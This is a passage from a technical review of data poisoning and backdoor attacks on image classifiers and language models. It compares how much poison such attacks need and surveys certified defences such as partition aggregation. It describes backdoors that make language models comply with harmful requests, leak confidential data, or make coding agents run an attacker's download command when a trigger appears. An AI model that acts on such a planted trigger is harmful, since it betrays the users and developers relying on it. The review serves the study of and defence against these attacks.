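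The amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs also depends on details of the attack. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes almost perfect success with the same proportion of the data poisoned, 0.01%. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, a patch in a fixed corner worked better than randomly placed patches when there were fewer than 300 poison images, and worse when there were more. Larger models were easier to backdoor. Models with one million parameters never learned the trigger, while those with 30 million learned it every time.

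The number of poison images mattered more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis measured how much more similar the embeddings of different images became when the patch was added to the images. With 300 poison images, the effect was about the same for datasets of 50,000 and three million images. With 75, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million. When targeting single photographs, they also tried a dataset of 15 million images, where 15 poison images succeeded 20% of the time. They describe this as not much harder, but the attack needed five times as many poison images to succeed half as often. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

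More recent attacks can work through the captions alone. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached success rates of up to 95.83% for single images and 98.68% for a trigger in the text. These are the best results from different tasks, so they do not show which target set is easier to attack.

### A benchmark for both kinds of attack

Most of these experiments used different networks, pixel limits and triggers. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to remove such differences. They consider the number of targets, one of the two ways in which backdoors differ from attacks on single images, "not essential", since an attack without a trigger could also aim at a collection of images.

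They first repeated each attack under roughly its original conditions and then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the results for the two backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Change from the original conditions | Hidden Trigger | Turner and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 86% |
| Normalised images with random crops and flips | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 18% | 80% |
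| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps | 59% | 10% |
| Extractor trained on a separate dataset | 25% | 2% |
| Trigger of 5 × 5 pixels | 33% (originally 8 × 8) | 97% (originally 3 × 3) |
| The other attack's trigger pattern | 51% | 2% |

Either attack can look strong or useless depending on the conditions. Some failures may be avoidable. For example, the benchmark version of Turner and colleagues' attack puts the trigger in only one corner, so it lacks their remedy for random crops and flips.

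Dataset size also affected the results, even though 1% of the images were poisoned every time. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poison images among 20,000 and 92% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Over the same increase, the success rate of Convex Polytope, which surrounds a single target with poison images, fell from 76% to 26%. A percentage alone is therefore not enough to describe a poisoning budget.

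In the benchmark, backdoor attackers could use any 5 × 5 pixel trigger, under the same limits on the poison as the single-image attacks. On CIFAR-10, they could alter at most 1% of the images and change each pixel by at most 8 steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose targets and classes at random. Each trial appears to test a backdoor on one triggered image, so that both kinds of attack have the same measure of success.

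Neither backdoor attack succeeded more than 10% of the time in any of the benchmark's tests. On CIFAR-10 with a known extractor, the Hidden Trigger attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 22% for feature collision aimed at one image. (The paper's appendix gives 2% and 16% for the same test.) On TinyImageNet, the figures were 3% and 49%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 poison budget from 25 to 250 images, feature collision rose to 93% but the Hidden Trigger attack stayed at 10%.

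They also asked how large a poisoning budget is realistic. For each CIFAR-10 class, they looked at the first 100 results of a Google image search, and the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, even poisoning 10% of one class would affect only 0.01% of the data.

### How the budget changes from one image to all triggered images

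The fairest comparisons use the same method, dataset, network, budget and pixel limit. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best, because it tests gradient matching and Sleeper Agent under the same conditions with very small budgets. The table combines its results with those of Geiping, Schwarzschild, Souri and their colleagues. All the victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch.

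| Dataset and poison budget | Pixel limit | One image | Triggered images, Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 images | 16 steps | 0% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images | 16 steps | 20% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 16 steps | 90% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 8 steps | 45% | 37% |
| ImageNet, 0.05% of images | 8 steps | 80% | 28% |

On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of attack do about equally well. The figures for single images with small budgets are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on only about ten attacks, so the backdoor's lead in the first two rows may be chance. On ImageNet, the single-image attack does clearly better. This may be partly because the trigger covered 1.8% of the image, compared with 6.25% on CIFAR-10.

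But the comparison still favours the backdoor, because Sleeper Agent chooses its poison images and retrains the surrogate, while the single-image attack does neither. Without these additions, the third row would be 90% for the single image against 34% for the backdoor. Geiping and colleagues got 36% when they aimed the same budget at four unrelated images. By this measure, all the triggered images of a class are about as hard to attack as four unrelated images. The number of inputs in T is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, because triggered images share a feature that the attacker can concentrate on.

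The columns also measure different things. The figure for one image is the share of attacks that succeed, and the figure for a trigger is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label, averaged over attacks. Both estimate the chance that a random attack works on a random image from its target set, so comparing the averages is reasonable. But at 13%, an attacker with a single target will usually fail, while one with a backdoor may be able to try the trigger on different images until it works.

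Better poison images can help the two attacks by different amounts. The 2024 paper's own method uses an image generator to produce new pictures of the right class that are already close to effective poison, then applies the usual attack to them. With 50 poison images, this raised the success rate from 20% to 70% for single images and from 29% to 48% for triggers. The generated pictures often had colours similar to the target's. This could explain the difference, since a picture can match the colours of one target more easily than those of every image that might carry the trigger.

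The gap between targeting one image and targeting a trigger was largest in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, where the poison could include the target photograph itself with a false caption. A clean-label attacker has to use other images, so having only one target helps less.

A backdoor can even need less poison than an attack on a single image if the attacker designs the trigger and includes it in the poison. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the faint pattern that stands out most from the normal variation of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so under their assumptions the best pattern makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. On CIFAR-10, they added this pattern to 20 correctly labelled images, changing each pixel by at most 10 steps, and reached a success rate of 95.72%. They used less poison than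 any of the single-image attacks in the table, even though the trigger has to work on images of every other class. Unlike Sleeper Agent, however, this attack puts the trigger in the training data, where a defender could find it. The attacker also has to alter the whole image at test time, so putting a sticker on a sign would not be enough.

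## Language models: trigger phrases and chosen topics

Most of the attacks described so far make a model pick a wrong label from a fixed list. A language model writes text, so the attacker must decide which texts count as a success. The target set T becomes a set of prompts, and the attacker's label becomes a chosen continuation or a kind of behaviour.

### The objective when the output is text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a continuation y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_k, is

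ℓ(θ; x, y) = −Σ ln p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1}).

If a model gives the three tokens of a continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it will write the whole continuation 36% of the time, and the loss is 1.02. An attacker who wants one exact text a can keep the earlier objective and choose P to minimise the average of ℓ(θ(P); x, a) over the prompts x in T.

Often many texts would suit him. If he wants the model to answer in German, he doesn't mind which German words it uses. Let s(x, y) be 1 if the text y shows the behaviour he wants and 0 otherwise. He then wants to

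choose P to maximise E[s(x, y)],

where x is a random prompt from T and y is the poisoned model's reply. The attack success rate is an estimate of this average. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce the behaviour on one attempt and not on the next.

As in *BadNets*, the attacker rarely has to solve the bilevel problem, because the poison can simply show the trigger followed by the behaviour. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and pretraining minimises the loss above on all of it, including the poison. (The term "clean-label" has no obvious meaning here, since web text comes without labels.)

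### 250 documents for every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of poison depends on its share of the training data. If it did, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. The researchers kept the number of poison documents fixed while the rest of the training set grew.

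They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the training data, with three runs for each number of documents, giving 72 models in total.

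The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and continue normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

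With 250 poison documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this 22-fold difference had no visible effect. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poison documents.

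In most of these runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets. The extra clean data might weaken the attack while a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples strengthens it, and the two effects could cancel. The runs with half and twice the data are a better test of dilution alone because the model stays the same. They gave similar results, but the amount of data varied only fourfold.

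Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a half-finished version, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poison examples the model had trained on. When a single training step contained many poison examples, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

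Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern with captioned images. The likely reason is that clean data never contain the trigger, which also limited the poison count in the linear example.

### Under a hundred examples in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too. T was the set of harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attacker wanted the model to comply with them. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For every poison example, the training data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the trigger reliably distinguished the harmful requests that were answered from those that were refused.

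Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison the attack needed. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) report a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000.

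The count does seem to grow a little. Souly and colleagues searched for formulas that fit their results. For the German backdoor, with m poison examples in a dataset of n, they found

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^m).

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives an m only 17% higher with 100,000 examples than with 1,000. The formula is rough, and puts the threshold at 32 to 37 poison examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiment, perhaps because the constant 0.9 is rounded. The 17% does not depend on that constant. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

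The victim's training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues increased the size of the training steps sixteenfold, the number of poison examples needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 90 to 20. The number needed is therefore near-constant only when the training settings stay the same.

To test whether the poisoned Llama model was still good at other things, it was given 100 easy science questions. It scored 75%, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned without poison and 95% for the original. Fine-tuning on this data clearly did harm, but the poison didn't add to it. Measuring an attacker's effect on clean accuracy therefore requires comparing the poisoned model with one that has had the same training without poison.

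### From gibberish to worse behaviour

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant because almost any random text counts as a success. Souly and colleagues chose it because it is also easy to measure during pretraining. They could not have measured compliance with harmful requests at that stage, because a freshly pretrained model will continue a harmful text whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Their measure is an average over 300 texts, so it doesn't give the share that turned into gibberish.

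Developers keep training models after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack's success rate slowly fell. They then imitated safety training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not include anything like it. Still, the result shows that later training can almost remove a backdoor that was strong after pretraining.

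By contrast, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic on "sleeper agents", in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. However, Anthropic had planted that backdoor by fine-tuning its own model, not by inserting documents into pretraining data. Souly and colleagues state that they do not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, which is all training after pretraining.

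### A command that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in pretraining and tracked it through to the finished agent, a model that operates a computer by writing commands. (Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this paper and the one by Souly and colleagues.) The attacker wants the agent to run a command that downloads and starts his program. He can change the program at any time, so he needn't decide in advance what it will do.

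The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training then used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, with a reward for commands that work.

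One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything at test time. This resembles a backdoor triggered by an ordinary model of sunglasses. The largest model responded almost equally to paths from the poison documents and to new ones, so it had learned the general pattern.

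Hu and colleagues also found that poisoned documents stating the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time using documents and 3.2% using conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the link from the prose as a fact about the world, which later training on clean conversations doesn't correct, but they did not test this explanation directly.

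The table shows results for the prose documents after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | Success in at least one of 32 samples | Success in a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
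| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models were easier to backdoor, although results varied a lot between runs with the same settings. The three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the first measure.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. On the same measure, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the path trigger was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% at the end. It rose at first because a freshly pretrained model can't yet answer as an agent, and the clean training taught it the format it needed to carry out the attack.

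Without a trigger, the finished models that had learned from prose documents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

### One sample or any of 32

Hu and colleagues sampled the model 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one sample contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and that the attacker only needs to succeed once. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to eventually gain access to some machine. But in the largest model, the path trigger works in 50.9% of single samples, compared with 92.7% when one success in 32 is enough. For the rare string, the single-sample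 rate is 1.8%. An image classifier gives one answer per image, so the single-sample rate is the one to compare with the success rates of image backdoors.

If every sample has the same independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − q)³².

In one run of the largest model with the rare string, q was about 4% on average. If every prompt had the same chance, the backdoor would have worked at least once in 32 samples on 73% of prompts, but it did so on only 20%. On those prompts, it worked about a fifth of the time. After a prompt fails, an attacker would therefore gain more from waiting for a different prompt than from repeating it.

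Reducing the amount of poisoned data sharply weakened the attack. The next table shows single training runs of the largest model, each on 100 billion tokens, with the rare string as the trigger.

| Share of poison | Poison documents | At least one of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

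Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order of the last two rows to chance. They stress that the backdoor persists even at 0.0005%, and it seems to be real, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. But a success rate of 0.07% is only about one sample in 1,400. In five further runs with only 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the attack never worked.

### Do the two results conflict?

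Souly and colleagues planted a reliable backdoor with 250 poison documents, while Hu and colleagues had no success with 250 and very little with 50,000. Part of the gap comes from counting in documents, because those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and those of Hu and colleagues only about 200. In tokens, the 250 documents in the first study (420,000 tokens) are closest to the 2,500 in the second (500,000 tokens). It isn't clear which unit is better. If the attack mainly requires the trigger to appear a certain number of times in training, documents are a better measure than tokens. Even with similar amounts of text, though, the attack by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size, while the one by Hu and colleagues almost never worked.

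The remaining differences are large. One study asked for any gibberish and measured it straight after pretraining. The other asked for a specific working command, in reply to a new kind of prompt, after three more stages of training. Souly and colleagues had themselves left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison. Putting the gibberish backdoor through the same post-training would show how much of the gap comes from the behaviour and how much from the later training. (Hu and colleagues describe the earlier paper as showing backdoors that survive post-training, but it makes no such claim.)

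Souly and colleagues mainly claim that a larger clean dataset doesn't require more poison documents. The experiments of Hu and colleagues hardly test this, because the dataset in the table above always has 100 billion tokens, so the number of poison documents and their share fall together. They did make a few runs with datasets of different sizes. With 50,000 poison documents and the rare string, the success rate in 32 samples was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. There is no clear trend, and each figure comes from one run. The middle model had a higher success rate than in any of its three main runs, which used ten times as many poison documents. These results are too erratic to confirm or refute the claim.

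So the two papers are compatible, but the 250-document figure covers only one simple behaviour, before post-training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Making a finished agent take a harmful action appears to require much more poisoned data, and these results don't yet show how the amount changes with the size of the dataset.

### Poison in the post-training data

Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is clean because developers usually collect it privately. That assumption is weaker for a company that adapts an existing model with downloaded datasets. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, security researchers at Microsoft, warned in the November 2026 post *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run malicious code. They treat post-training as part of the software supply chain, in which one compromised component can affect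 everyone who builds on it.

An attacker at this stage needs much less data in absolute terms, because the datasets are small and the model has already learned how to act. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* tests a tool-using agent and a web-browsing agent. Poisoning 2% of the training traces (recordings of an agent at work) made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

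ServiceNow also found a backdoor that survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data, but Souly and colleagues found that training Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The two studies used different behaviours, models and clean data, so it would be unwise for a developer to count on further training to remove a backdoor, or for an attacker to count on the backdoor lasting.

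### A topic instead of a trigger

An attacker can also skip the trigger and let T be every prompt about some topic. These prompts occur naturally, as in the attacks on subpopulations, so people cause the behaviour by asking ordinary questions.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to a popular dataset for training language models, trained models on the poisoned data, and counted harmful answers. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

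Even if the 4.8% means percentage points, it is about one extra harmful answer in 20, far below the success rates of the stronger backdoors. The test prompts were also adversarial, so the figure may not apply to patients' ordinary questions. A small rise could still harm many people if the model is popular, because false information about a treatment can affect anyone who asks about it, whereas a backdoor affects only people whose prompts contain the trigger.

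The near-constant count of poison documents probably doesn't carry over to topics. Clean text never contains a rare trigger, but it does discuss vaccines and heart disease, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of that text, which dilutes the poison. Suppose a dataset has 100 billion tokens, and one million of them (0.001%) are misinformation about one disease. If four million clean tokens discuss the disease, the poison is a fifth of the text about it. If 400 million do, the poison is about 0.25%. The poison's share of the text on a topic should matter more than the number of poison documents or their share of the whole dataset. Obscure topics would then be much easier to poison than popular ones, just as obscure company names suited the attack on SpamBayes.

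A topic also gives the defender an advantage, because there is no secret phrase to guess. Anyone who asks the model about the disease and knows the right answer can notice the problem. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal it in this case, evidently because they didn't test for the false claims. Alber and colleagues instead compared a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four fifths of the answers it flagged were harmful.

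Poisoned training data is only one way misinformation can reach a patient. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* accepts that good benchmark scores don't show that a medical model is safe. But for tools that look up documents or act as agents, it says that malicious instructions in the material they read during use are often a more pressing risk than poisoning. An attacker who can write such material doesn't need access to the training data.

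## Defences and guarantees for a single input

A developer who tests a poisoned model on ordinary inputs will usually see nothing wrong, because the test set contains few or none of the attacker's targets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Han and colleagues, accuracy varied between undefended networks with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points. One extra mistake among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a developer would not notice it.

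A proof about average accuracy has the same gap. Even if a developer could prove that a model will classify at least 95% of ordinary inputs correctly whatever poison the attacker adds, the attacker could design the poison so that the one photograph he wants misclassified is among the other 5%. Protection against a targeted attack therefore requires a certificate for the particular input, which is a proof that the model's prediction on it can't change while the poison stays within a stated budget.

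### One vote for each poison example

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that provides such certificates for deep networks. The defender takes three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example, and use it to sort the examples into k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
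2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all k models and output the label with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. This would not hold if the defender assigned examples to parts by their position in the file, because one insertion near the start could move all the later examples into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the order of the examples and the random seed.

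Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 30 votes for "stop", 15 for "speed limit" and 5 for other labels. The attacker does best by moving votes from "stop" straight to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two each time. After seven inserted examples the vote is at worst 23 to 22, and "stop" still wins. After eight it could be 22 to 23. In general, the certified budget is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down.

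(Ties go to the class with the lower number. If that is the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the gap.)

The poison can be any image with any label. The attacker may even know the hash function and adjust pixel values so that eight poison images land in eight different parts. An extreme outlier, like the single point that planted a backdoor in a linear classifier, can still change only one vote. But most of the image attacks described earlier alter existing images. Each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion and may change two parts, so a certificate for seven changes covers only three altered images.

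The defender can count the votes even if the training data already contain poison. If the models trained on those data vote 30 to 15, every dataset within seven insertions or deletions gives the same label. This includes the clean dataset, provided the attacker made no more than seven such changes. A wide margin is not evidence that the attacker stayed within that limit, since 40 poison images might produce 40 votes for the wrong label.

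### What the certificates cost in accuracy

The table shows results for Levine and Feizi's method, which they abbreviate as DPA. The median certified budget is the number of insertions and deletions at which the ensemble still provably classifies half of all test images correctly. The attacker may use the whole budget on each image separately, as in an attack on a single target.

| Data | Models | Median certified budget | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Average accuracy of one model |
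|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

With k models the certified budget can't exceed k/2, so large certificates require many models. Each model then has fewer training examples and makes more mistakes. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models with 20 images each still form a good ensemble. On CIFAR-10, 50 models with 1,000 images each lose over 20 percentage points of accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

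A budget of nine on CIFAR-10 covers four altered images. Gradient matching altered 500 images in most experiments, and even the checkerboard trigger needed 20. The ensemble might still resist these attacks, but the certificates don't guarantee it.

The certificates are much larger if the defender can assume that the attacker changes only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models together reached 89.0% accuracy and a median certified budget of 392 label changes. The assumption fails for clean-label poisoning, which changes images rather than labels.

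Later work improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each training example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poison examples. If this is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible.

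Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced training time by using narrower networks as the number of models grew. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, though predictions took six to eight times as long. But 16 models can certify predictions against at most eight insertions into a dataset of 1.28 million images.

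### Certificates for inputs with a trigger

The proof holds for any input, including one with a backdoor trigger. If a stop sign has a sticker on it, the models vote on the image with the sticker, and the margin gives the number of poison examples needed to change that vote. The defender doesn't have to know that the sticker is a trigger. This is a practical benefit of treating a backdoor as targeted poisoning, where a triggered image is one more possible target.

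The certificate guarantees only that the ensemble gives the label it would have given without poison, and that label may be wrong. The CIFAR-10 ensemble misclassifies 30% of clean images, and a sticker covering part of a sign can cause a mistake even without poisoning. Wang and Feizi therefore say that the method protects against backdoors if the trigger would fail on an unpoisoned model.

Adding up these certificates over many images can also exaggerate the danger of a backdoor. Each certificate is calculated as if the attacker could choose new poison for that image, which suits an attack on one image better than a backdoor, where the same poison has to work on all of them. For example, two triggered images might each change label after eight insertions, but in different parts of the training data, so an attacker limited to eight insertions couldn't flip both.

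### Ordinary training, with a worst case over triggers

DPA requires the developer to train in an unusual way. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates what poison could do to a single network trained normally. At each training step, the method computes lower and upper limits for every parameter that hold for any permitted poison. The range between them starts at zero width and grows during training. If every network within the final ranges gives an input the same label, that label is certified.

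They bound the success of targeted and backdoor attacks separately. Let x₁ to x_N be the inputs of interest, and let Sᵢ be the set of acceptable outputs for xᵢ. For a targeted attack, they bound

the maximum over permitted P of the share of inputs xᵢ for which the model's output on xᵢ is outside Sᵢ.

For a backdoor, let V(xᵢ) be the set of all versions of xᵢ that the attacker could produce at test time, for example by changing each pixel slightly. They bound

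the maximum over permitted P of the share of inputs xᵢ for which the model's output on some member of V(xᵢ) is outside Sᵢ.

If V(xᵢ) contains only xᵢ, the backdoor and targeted bounds are the same. If it contains only xᵢ with one fixed sticker, the backdoor bound is the targeted bound for the stickered images, consistent with the formal reduction. With a larger V(xᵢ), the attacker can choose a different change for each input after seeing the trained model. This attacker is stronger than one limited to a single sticker and may not need poison at all. In a test on retinal scans, allowing test-time changes of only 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even without poisoning. A backdoor bound can therefore be weak mainly because the model is easy to fool at test time.

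DPA, a partitioning method, can certify a triggered image once it arrives, so Sosnin and colleagues' claim that their method can reason about backdoors and partitioning methods can't seems too strong. But DPA's vote on the clean image doesn't show what would happen with every possible trigger, so a developer who wants that assurance in advance needs the worst case over V.

The models in these tests were small. For the retinal scans, the researchers fine-tuned the last part of a network with two convolutional layers that classified scans as normal or abnormal. An attacker who could change only labels had to change about 600 in each batch of 6,000 to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned the last layers of a larger network that predicts steering angles. The limits on the parameters are deliberately loose because they allow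 for the worst poison for every parameter at once, and they get looser with more layers and more training steps. For label changes on MNIST, the method did not beat DPA at any budget, although it needed only one model and DPA needed 3,000.

### Exact answers for small linear models

An exact method avoids this looseness but takes far more computation. The February 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues expresses the poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables. Solving it gives both the best possible attack and the tightest possible certificate. If the solver runs out of time, its current bound is still a valid certificate.

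All the models were single linear layers, with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten features. The earlier range-based methods gave no guarantees on these datasets. The experiments covered only indiscriminate attacks. The paper describes how to extend the problem to targeted attacks, by counting the test inputs that get the attacker's label, and to backdoors, by also letting the attacker change the test inputs.

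In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (November 2025) handle larger datasets by leaving out the training process. They consider one test input without a trigger and an attacker who can only change training labels. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and they compute upper and lower bounds on it.

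- For the lower limit, they split the training data into parts, solve the problem exactly for each part and add up the answers. A classifier that fits all the changed labels also fits those in each part, so the true number can't be smaller than this sum.
- For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test input with the wanted label, train a classifier, and count the original training labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly.

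The experiments covered 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples and up to 784 features. For telling handwritten 0s from 4s, the average upper limit was 10.8 changes among 1,404 examples, and one test digit needed only two. The average lower limit was 0.03, so hardly any test digit had a useful guarantee. On the largest dataset, census records, the average upper limit was 2,542 and the average lower limit was 87, but the lower limit was above zero for only 15% of test inputs.

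These limits are also hard to apply to a real victim, whose classifier need not fit every label. If the best linear classifier gets 1,000 clean training labels wrong, the robustness of every test input is at least 1,000, even for an input that the victim's classifier already gives the attacker's label. The upper limit can instead be too low, because it shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may choose another one. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels behind the upper limit and retrained, the digits got the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On most of the other datasets, the attack worked more than half the time.

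### When the poisoner knows the test input

Learning theory can show how well any defence could do. A class of models is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner, given enough clean examples, can almost always get the error as low as one likes, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The basic definition assumes that the class contains a perfect model. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied what happens when an attacker sees the test input before choosing the poison, in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*.

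They found that learnability depends on how the attacker's budget grows with the dataset. If the budget grows more slowly than the dataset, so that the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable, and the learner can certify its predictions. The proof builds on the idea behind DPA. If the budget is a fixed share of the data, the attacker can in some cases raise the expected error to nearly 100%.

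*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share η of the training data, the best error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For straight lines that separate points in a plane, d is 3.

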